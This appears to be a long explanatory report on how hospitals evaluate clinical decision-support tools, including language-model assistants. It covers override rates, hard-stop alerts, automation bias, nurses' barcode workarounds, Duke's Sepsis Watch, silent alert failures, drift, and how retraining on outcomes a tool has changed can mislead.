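But the measure could hide the problem if most alerts are irrelevant. In the study where 7.3% of alerts were relevant, a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately 92.7% of the time. A doctor who read alerts carefully at first and later overrode them all might even appear to improve. A hospital could avoid this by measuring responses to relevant alerts separately.

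### Making an alert harder to override

If clinicians ignore a warning that matters, a hospital can try to force them to comply. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The warning was against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

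The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already the usual practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order, which the researchers called a nearly hard stop. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*).

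The trial counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Responses were successful for 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have set off the alert. The hard stop was most effective in the first three months and became steadily less effective, although the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have tired of the alert or learned how to get past it.

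The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The alert had appeared for 52 patients in that group, so about one in 13 was affected. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had at first questioned the trial because it was so sure the hard stop would work that it thought withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

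A doctor who gave up on an antibiotic counted as a success whether or not the patient needed it. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many were injured.

Hard stops could still suit orders that are almost never justified. This drug combination is sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV. About 300 patients a year at the Pennsylvania hospitals were still receiving both drugs when the trial was published. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber, who can then explain an unusual case before anyone blocks the treatment.

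### Making acceptance the goal

A hospital could instead aim for advice that clinicians accept, but the acceptance rate is a proxy outcome and can rise without any improvement in the advice. A hospital might still choose this target because acceptance is easy to count and advice can't help if everyone rejects it.

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model assistant in the health records of an academic medical centre. Clinicians could ask it questions about a patient and rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. They rated only 1.6% of 74,729 interactions. The paper used these ratings to train a model that predicts, before the assistant answers, whether the clinician will reject the answer.

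The prediction model predicted rejection with an AUROC of 0.72 when it used the question, the clinician's role, the department and the language model that would answer, and 0.62 when it used the question alone. Knowing who was asking therefore helped, partly because different groups had different standards. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and the heart failure that had led to the admission. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may have found broad summaries enough for their work.

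If the hospital withdrew the assistant from the cardiology physicians, the department's rejection rate would fall from 20% to 2.5%. But the answers would be no better, and the hospital would lose the users most likely to report a serious omission. The ratings do not show whether the nurse practitioners received more accurate answers or noticed fewer errors.

Withholding answers that clinicians will probably reject has a similar effect. Clinicians rejected the answers to 168 (39%) of the 427 rated questions in the test period. At one tested threshold, the hospital would withhold 135 answers, and the rejection rate among the rest would fall to 30%. But clinicians had accepted 55 of the withheld answers.

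Unell and colleagues recognise that clinicians may reject a correct answer because its style or content does not suit their needs. They argue that accuracy tests miss this problem, and they are right that a hospital should want to know about it. They also suggest a milder use of the predictions, such as triggering a warning or an extra check. Catching 99% of rejections this way would require flagging 415 of the 427 answers, so clinicians would have little reason to pay attention to the flag.

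### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. It makes a high acceptance rate hard to interpret, because clinicians may have accepted some advice that was wrong.

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

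Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received a set with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. Because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, the trial measures how doctors respond to wrong advice, not how often a language model gives it. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the set with errors was worse than no advice.

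In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language-model assistant's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 219 cases, either the physician's first answer or the assistant's was right, but not both.

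| | Physician gave up the first answer for the assistant's | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong at first | 110 | 61 |
| Assistant wrong, physician right at first | 17 | 31 |

Physicians failed to adopt correct advice in 36% of cases and gave up a correct answer for incorrect advice in 35%. Counting acceptances and overrides would not separate good decisions from bad ones, because the acceptances included 110 corrections and 17 new errors, while the overrides included 31 good decisions and 61 bad ones.

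In this experiment, the physicians were right in 141 of the 219 cases, and they would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the assistant. Accepting its advice more often would therefore have helped on average. Accepting more alerts would have done harm in the study of drug alerts where only 7.3% were relevant. Whether a hospital should want more acceptance depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the clinician, which the acceptance rate does not measure.

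When the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one cited passage supported its answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not control which citations appeared convincing, so physicians already inclined to agree with the assistant may have judged the passages more favourably. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions without the assistant, so reconsidering alone may account for some of the overall improvement.

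Estimates of how common automation bias is depend on the task and on what researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors more serious.

Making advice harder to reject may also make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. The task was not medical, but a hard stop on a mistaken alert also adds effort to making the correct decision.

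### What overrides reveal about the hospital's goal

Override data are most useful when a hospital also reviews the alerts. If clinicians override most allergy alerts and reviewers usually agree with their decisions, the hospital can correct the allergy records or narrow the rule. The kidney alerts in Nanji and colleagues' study need a different response, because prescribers overrode 78% of them and reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Switching off these alerts would lower the override rate but also remove warnings that could protect patients.

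Overrides can also show that clinicians and managers want different things. Prescribers in the same study overrode 85% of alerts recommending a drug from the preferred list. Hospitals and insurers often draw up such lists to control costs. A doctor may decline to switch a patient who is doing well on another drug, even though she understands the alert and it correctly applies the list. The hospital would have to decide when the saving justifies changing a patient's treatment, because a more accurate alert would not resolve that disagreement.

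Some disagreements never appear in the override log. Clinicians can avoid an alert by finding another way to place the order, or ignore a language model's comment by leaving their notes unchanged. The log also omits patients for whom the software should have raised an alert but did not, so a hospital that sent no alerts would have no overrides, and its log would not show which patients the software had missed.

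Even a careful review of overrides covers only part of how an alert affects a patient's health. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five assessed clinical outcomes. A hospital that wants fewer drug injuries has to count them, including injuries to patients whose doctors accepted the alert and to patients for whom no alert appeared.

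## How staff work around and repair the tools

Besides overriding alerts, staff respond to an ill-fitting tool in other ways that the override log misses or records misleadingly. They may bypass it, for example by giving a drug without first doing the required scan. They may give it an input that lets them continue working, such as a barcode copied from a patient's wristband. Or they may repair it by doing extra work to make its output useful.

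Bypassing and feeding are workarounds, informal ways of getting work done that avoid or change a tool's intended use. A scoping review, *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, found examples involving order-entry screens, health records, infusion pumps and the barcode checks hospitals use when nurses give drugs.

### Skipped scans and copied wristbands

In a barcode check, the nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the doctor's order. If either doesn't match, it warns the nurse. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008) covers these checks at five US hospitals. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues watched nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

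The design requires the nurse, the computer cart, the drug and the patient to be in one place, and both barcodes to be readable. Nurses often could not meet these conditions. Some patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, or were asleep. Some carts did not fit into patients' rooms, and others had to stay plugged into a hallway socket. On some drugs, a sticker reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

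Nurses could bypass the scan, give the drug and enter a reason, which the system recorded as an override. They did this for 10.3% of the drug doses in the log and 4.2% of the patient checks. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides, so the hospitals could see what to fix. But for 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, nurses reported only that the barcode would not scan, so the fault could have been in the label, the scanner or the software.

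Other nurses scanned a copy of the patient's barcode instead of scanning the patient. They attached copies to doorjambs, supply cupboards and clipboards, or wore them on belt rings and sleeves. The system still recorded a correct match, although the scan proved only that the nurse had the patient's barcode, and no alarm would sound if the nurse then walked into the wrong room.

The table shows this and other workarounds that Koppel and colleagues documented.

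| What the nurse did | Why | What the system recorded | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a drug without scanning the wristband | The wristband was unreadable or the patient was asleep | An override | The wrong patient gets the drug |
| Scanned a copy of the wristband | It saved time and effort | A correct match | The wrong patient gets the drug |
| Scanned one packet several times | The full dose came in several packets that looked alike | The full dose of the right drug | One packet contains a different drug or strength |
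| Gave 4 mg from a 10 mg syringe | Recording a partial dose took extra steps | A dose of 10 mg | Staff rely on the wrong dose later |
| Recorded a drug as given before the patient took it | Preparing or swallowing the drug took time | A completed dose | The patient never takes it |

Only the first of these five reliably appears as an exception. A hospital that judged the system by its override rate could count the other four as correct use.

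Koppel and colleagues did not measure how many patients the workarounds harmed, but they did find that the checks were useful. Over a later year at four of the hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 warnings about a mismatched drug or patient, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Some of that protection is lost when a nurse scans a barcode on a doorjamb instead of the one on the patient's wristband.

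The nurses also knew that researchers were watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. A Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, avoided this problem through disguised observation in four hospitals. The causes of workarounds have persisted. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, lists unusable barcodes, poor network connections and software that does not fit nurses' work.

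### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital's staff repaired Sepsis Watch, a tool that was already fairly accurate. An earlier warning system had caused alert fatigue without improving patients' outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explain that the designers therefore sent Sepsis Watch's warnings to rapid response nurses, who work throughout the hospital and could monitor emergency patients on a tablet.

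The tablet showed a black card for each patient who already met the criteria for sepsis and a red card for each patient at high risk. The nurse was supposed to review the chart and phone the emergency physician in charge. If the physician agreed sepsis was likely, the nurse would make sure the patient received the recommended treatments and tests. In the month before launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and physicians, but the nurses still had to work out how to make the calls succeed.

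For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after launch. The nurses had never seen the patients they were calling about, and the physicians often did not know the nurses. If the physician was resuscitating someone, the nurse might have to wait an hour or two. Some physicians worried about being sued if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who later developed sepsis.

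Physicians also asked why the model had rated a patient as high risk, but its output included no reasons. "I wouldn’t have a good answer because it’s based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, a nurse, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes the methods nurses developed for calling physicians about sepsis. The nurses read the emergency staff's notes before calling and mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had looked at the case. They covered several patients from one area of the department in a single call, avoided calling just before shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They also asked how the physicians were doing to gauge their mood. When a physician was not worried about sepsis, the nurses generally deferred.

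In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' work repair work because the nurses had to mend working relationships that the new tool had disrupted. Elish and Watkins describe such work as often hidden and undervalued.

Repair also caused problems. Nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the chart before calling about a high-risk patient, which shortened the advance warning. Physicians found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. One said they could count on a call an hour after ordering blood cultures. The hospital later stopped requiring calls about patients for whom physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

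### Why the logs make a repaired tool look self-sufficient

Duke's managers received weekly reports on how many patients appeared in the Sepsis Watch application, how long they stayed on its first screen, how many moved to the treatment screen, and how many of those received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. When a physician confirmed that a patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse also wrote a note in the health record.

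The weekly measures did not include chart reviews, unanswered calls or conversations that ended with a decision not to treat. Measures that were affected by this work could be hard to interpret. If a patient stayed on the first screen for 90 minutes, the report would show the same delay whether the nurse was waiting for a blood test or the physician was busy with an emergency.

In the silent trial before launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk. If the chart review and call for each patient took ten minutes, the nurses would spend three and a half hours a day on work that the weekly reports left out.

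Suppose another hospital sees Duke's reports, installs the software and sends the red cards straight to its physicians, with no one to check the charts first or choose a good time to call. Duke's emergency physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore automated alerts than a phone call, so the second hospital could get much worse results even if the model were just as accurate.

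Nurses' judgement can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags ten patients. A nurse rules out four after reading their charts and calls the physician about the other six, and the physician treats four of them. Someone who counted only the calls would find that the physician agreed with 67% of the warnings, but only 40% of the model's flags led to treatment.

It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed to any improvement. According to Royer's summary of *Repairing Innovation* (2020), hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care, but Elish and Watkins wondered if the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds. One emergency physician described becoming more vigilant while expecting the next call. A hospital could test this by having some nurses make similar calls using a simple checklist instead of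 the model, then comparing the results.

### The wrong prediction or the wrong recipient

Repair is harder when the tool predicts something other than what its user needs to know. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of child welfare, where a case worker may need to know whether a child is in immediate danger, but the software predicts the long-term risk that someone will refer the family again. Even a correct long-term prediction may not help the case worker decide whether to act immediately.

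The same mismatch can occur within a single illness. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one getting worse and the other recovering, whose measurements are identical at one moment. A model that uses only those measurements gives both the same prediction, although one may soon need critical care and the other may be ready to go home. To manage an illness, clinicians need to know which way each patient is heading. A nurse could supply that information from the chart, but developers could also build a model that uses earlier measurements.

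Users may also try to draw conclusions that a prediction cannot support. In the English fall-prevention programme that Reinmund and colleagues studied, users tried to choose which services to offer a person by looking at the factors that had most influenced that person's risk score. But the developers had chosen those factors because they helped to predict falls, and services could not change many of them. A service cannot reduce someone's age, for instance, even if age predicts falls very well.

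In the other common mismatch, the prediction may be useful but does not reach the person who makes the decision. Reinmund and colleagues describe a tool that generated patients' medical histories for clinicians, who rarely saw them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. Similarly, when the cart stayed in the hallway, a nurse at the bedside could not see the barcode alarm warning that the drug was for someone else.

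Duke's team found and corrected one such error. At first, the rapid response nurse phoned the charge nurse, who managed the intake of emergency patients and was expected to pass the message on. The team then had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse, who could give the antibiotics that a physician had already ordered.

It was less clear who should get the first call. Emergency physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they were already good at recognising sepsis and that the tool would be more useful to doctors in training or to hospitals with fewer resources. They also had to pass each message on to the residents and nurses caring for the patient. But the attending physician had the authority to confirm the diagnosis, so calling someone else would have added a step before treatment. Changing who gets the call is usually easier than changing what a model predicts, but it can still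 mean choosing between the person with the authority to decide and the person best placed to act.

### Rooms and shifts the designers did not plan for

A tool with a suitable target and recipient may still not suit the place where people use it. Clinics in Thailand used Google software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In an evaluation cited by Reinmund and colleagues, Beede and colleagues found that photographs taken in rooms that were not dark were of lower quality. A model's accuracy on good photographs cannot make up for the lack of a suitable room. Staff might be able to darken the room or retake the picture, but that gives them more work and makes patients wait longer.

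Staff can be as short of time as they are of space. A 2026 trial tested SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Doctors' use still fell from 68% to 30% over the trial.

Doctors also used the software less as their shifts went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it would have a 29% chance four hours later. Doctors have to open the software to get advice, so those who leave it closed have no advice to override.

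Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also have more unfinished work later in a shift. Fatigue within shifts does not readily explain why use fell over the four weeks, since every week included both early and late hours. Doctors may have learned when the advice was worth the time. The odds that they used the software were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing to use it where it helped.

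### Violations to stop or evidence to use

Some people see workarounds as safety violations that hospitals should eliminate. Barcode checks strongly support this view. Nurses give the drug at the last stage of the process, when anyone else is unlikely to catch a mistake, and scanning a copied wristband defeats the check while making the record look correct. Not every workaround helps patients, either. In one study in the scoping review, nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

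The other view is that workarounds are evidence of goals the designers left out. A nurse who skips a scan may be trying to give an urgent drug quickly or let a patient sleep. Taking an uncovered scanner into an isolation room would contaminate it, and a plastic cover could interfere with scanning. The hospital also wants prompt treatment and infection control, but the barcode system measures only whether the right patient gets the right drug.

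Koppel and colleagues lean towards this second view. None of the workarounds they found were malicious, and they argue that repeating or adding rules may not reduce them. They think following the policy should almost always be easier than working around it. They also accept that a workaround can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, so it isn't safe just because staff had a good reason for it.

A hospital can use both views by asking what the check was for and whether the workaround still serves that purpose. A nurse who cannot scan a damaged wristband but confirms the patient's name and date of birth has still checked the patient's identity. The hospital should stop nurses from scanning a barcode on the doorjamb instead, because that does not confirm who the patient is. But it also needs to replace the carts that do not fit through the door, or nurses will have the same reason to find another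 shortcut.

If managers demand fewer overrides before they fix the wristbands and scanners, a nurse with an unreadable wristband has a reason to scan a copy instead. The override rate then falls because the system falsely records a successful check instead of the problem with the wristband.

Nurses used a less risky workaround when they began filling out a standard paper form alongside the tablet. Duke's developers used the form to improve the software. They let nurses comment on every patient, raised the comment limit from 80 to 200 characters, and added a flag for tests and treatments that a physician had ordered but staff had not yet completed.

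## How a tool's fit changes after it goes live

Duke's nurses could see where Sepsis Watch fell short because they filled the gaps themselves every day. Drift, a gap that widens over time, is easier to miss. It can begin when someone changes a drug code, the mix of patients changes, the tool alters the outcomes it predicts, or staff gradually stop responding to it.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

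Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid underactive, so the record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that the fault lasted until February 2013, when one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the reminder and it did not appear.

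The number of reminders fell slowly, as patients with the new code replaced those with the old one. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their doctors still received reminders. New patients had the new code, but they would not have needed a reminder until after their first year. Wright and colleagues used the trend outside the faulty period to estimate that 33,293 reminders should have appeared during it. Only 23,519 did, a shortfall of 29%. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing reminders, since one patient can set off many.

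The team then plotted daily counts for all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had also mostly or entirely stopped appearing for 850 days, although Massachusetts law requires regular testing. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which answers counted, so no child could meet them. The official change log did not record the edit, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

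Staff notice unwanted alerts much sooner. A software upgrade at the same hospital produced 1.24 million alerts when about 381,000 were expected, and the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included a suggestion to order a mammogram. Many users reported the problem immediately.

These faults also occur at other hospitals. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes 68 cases from 14 US sites, 31 of which began after the alert had gone live. Alerts appeared when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. The count of missing alerts is probably too low, because users reported more than half of the cases and people rarely complain about an alert they never saw. At one hospital, a connection to an outside service that checked imaging orders failed for four days, and alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained. Automated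 monitoring of alert counts caught the failure, but a slow decline like the one in Boston would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Different patients and a different workload

A tool can work as designed and produce a very different number of alerts when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* followed Epic's first sepsis model through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table compares daily figures for two weeks, one beginning three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the other beginning three weeks after it.

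| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | Down 35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | Up 43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but that can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the share with an alert would have reached just 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from higher scores among the patients in hospital, many of whom were sicker.

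The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show that the model became worse at finding sepsis. Even a correct alert could have been less useful than before, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection and may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

Slower changes can barely affect the AUROC. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017. The model estimated each patient's probability of admission, and the sum of these probabilities gave a forecast of the beds needed. On visits from 2018 to 2023, the average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the original data. But the average error in the bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds a day, at a hospital with roughly 60 admissions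 a day. The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer added up to the right total.

Retraining the model every six months on all the data to date cut the average error to 4.02 beds, though the error still grew over the six years. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a similar simulation of children's admissions. Without retraining, the bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell from 2.47 to 1.78.

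### When a tool prevents what it predicts

Retraining was safe in those simulations because nobody had acted on the predictions. Most clinical tools are meant to change what happens to patients, which makes later records harder to interpret.

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra help. Staff respond to the alerts, and treatment prevents 20 of those deteriorations. Only 20 of the 100 flagged patients are now recorded as deteriorating, so the measured positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%. The tool looks half as good because staff acted on its alerts and prevented the other 20 deteriorations.

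The AUROC falls too. Suppose the ward has another 900 patients whom the tool does not flag, and 40 of them deteriorate. If the tool outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which drops from 0.72 to 0.62 once treatment starts to work.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that clinicians may lose trust in a tool and stop using it when successful treatment makes its predictions look wrong. Their example is a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

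A true loss of accuracy could produce the same numbers if, for example, the patients had changed and only 20 of the 100 would have deteriorated even without help. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a tool's recommendations. The tool cannot have prevented many deteriorations if clinicians rarely followed them. Even if they usually did, the hospital still needs a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not have the tool.

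### When a prediction makes itself true

Conversely, a harmful tool can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case. A medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, using a model based on how fast the tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would help, and their early deaths match the model's predictions.

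In an invented example, the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but without it only 20 of the fast group survive. After the centre adopts the model, 20 more people die within six months. The AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

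A tool's AUROC can rise after launch because the tool helped patients. If the centre had previously treated nobody and the model directed an effective treatment to people with a good outlook, that group would do better, widening the gap in outcomes between them and other patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that interpreting the direction of the change requires knowing how patients were treated before and whom the model selects for treatment. Their proof covers a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, but do not show how often such cases occur in hospitals.

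### Retraining on outcomes the tool has changed

Regular updating is increasingly common advice, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Updating is appropriate when patients or codes have changed, but if the tool itself has changed the outcomes, updating can undo its benefit.

A model retrained on the new records estimates a 20% risk for patients like the 100 flagged earlier. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new model does not flag such patients, staff stop giving them extra help, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate. The next round of retraining raises the estimate back to 40%, and the alerts return.

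The retrained model has estimated the wrong quantity correctly. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, write what the first model estimates as E[Y | X], the risk of outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X. The second model estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

which is the risk for the same patient after staff have seen the first model's score, ρ₀, and acted on it. When the second model replaces the first, that score disappears, and so does the help it prompted.

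Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining oscillates in this way indefinitely when the response is strong enough, roughly when a one-point rise in the score lowers the actual risk by a point or more. With a weaker response, the scores settle, but that can be harmful too. Suppose staff give more help as the score rises, so that a score of 40% prevents 40% of deteriorations and a score of 24% prevents 24%. Successive models will predict risks of 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and then settle near 29%. Of the 100 patients, 24 deteriorate under the first model and about 29 under the settled one, even though the settled model's predictions match what happens.

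Retraining can also make a pessimistic prediction more pessimistic. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. It refuses her ECMO and she dies, as do others like her, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would not find out from these patients, because none of them received it. Some of them might have died even with ECMO, but *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that acting on a prediction can hinder learning even when it does not change the outcome.

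One possible fix, from *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That leaves less data to learn from, and someone has to identify those outcomes. Liley and colleagues discuss another option, which is to keep a group of patients for whom the hospital does not use the score. The score then doesn't affect their records, but these patients miss any help it would have brought.

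### Whether staff responses fade

A tool's benefit can shrink because people respond to it less, as they did to the hard stop in Strom's trial. The benefit of defaults, which are settings that apply unless someone changes them, might last longer because defaults do not interrupt anyone. In *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, Wang (2026) followed two defaults for 46 months in the outpatient departments of a Chinese hospital. One filled in a conservative low dose, and the other listed the recommended way of giving a drug first on the menu.

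Dose errors immediately fell by 39% and route errors by 46% (a route is how a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or injection). Dose errors then rose by about 0.9% a month and route errors by about 2.5%. At those rates, route errors would return to their earlier level in about two years and dose errors in nearly five.

This looks like fading, but the evidence is inconclusive. Wang compared the trend after the defaults with the trend before them. The change was statistically significant for routes but not for doses, and for neither after adjustment for seasonal patterns. The estimates also imply that both kinds of error had been falling before the defaults, by roughly 3% a month for routes and 5% for doses. Errors could not have kept falling at that rate forever, so part of the apparent change may be the earlier decline levelling off. The study had no comparison group, so new staff, new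 drugs or a different mix of patients could also have pushed errors up.

An American study, *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, found that a default raised the share of prescriptions that followed guidelines by 11 percentage points at an academic medical centre, with no significant change in trend afterwards. Neither result shows how long defaults last. A monthly count of how often doctors changed the default would be more direct evidence than the error rate, which many other things affect.

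### What a steady AUROC can hide

If staff on the hypothetical ward stop responding to alerts, the number of flagged patients who deteriorate will return to 40 out of 100. The positive predictive value will again be 40% and the AUROC 0.72, so the tool will appear to have recovered even though it no longer helps patients.

The table sets this case beside others on the same ward and the radiotherapy example.

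| What happens after launch | AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Staff act on alerts and prevent deterioration | Falls from 0.72 to 0.62 | 20 fewer deteriorate |
| Staff later stop acting | Rises from 0.62 to 0.72 | 20 more deteriorate |
| Staff ignore the alerts from the start | Stays at 0.72 | None |
| Flagged patients get a drug that does not prevent deterioration but damages some patients' kidneys | Stays at 0.72 | Some are harmed |
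| The centre withholds radiotherapy from people it would help | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | 20 more die within six months |

A tool can also help patients while its AUROC stays steady. If an alert leads to earlier antibiotics and a patient survives sepsis that would have killed her, she still counts as a sepsis case, so the accuracy figures do not change.

Calibration has a similar limit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after clinicians start using it to choose treatments, then either the treatments did not change or the changes did not affect the predicted outcome. Perfectly stable calibration is therefore a reason to doubt that a tool meant to prevent that outcome is working. The steady weekly AUROC at Mass General Brigham came from a silent trial, in which clinicians could not see the scores, so it could not reveal any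 of these effects.

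## Whether decision support improves patients' outcomes

Accuracy figures cannot show whether a tool helps patients. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians had the tool with similar patients whose clinicians did not. Many of these studies report only process measures, which record what clinicians did, such as how soon they gave antibiotics. At Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain that uses the language-model assistant AI Consult, researchers measured both clinicians' work and patients' recovery.

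### Fewer errors in the notes

In 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits handled by 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and independent physicians looked for errors in the notes. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

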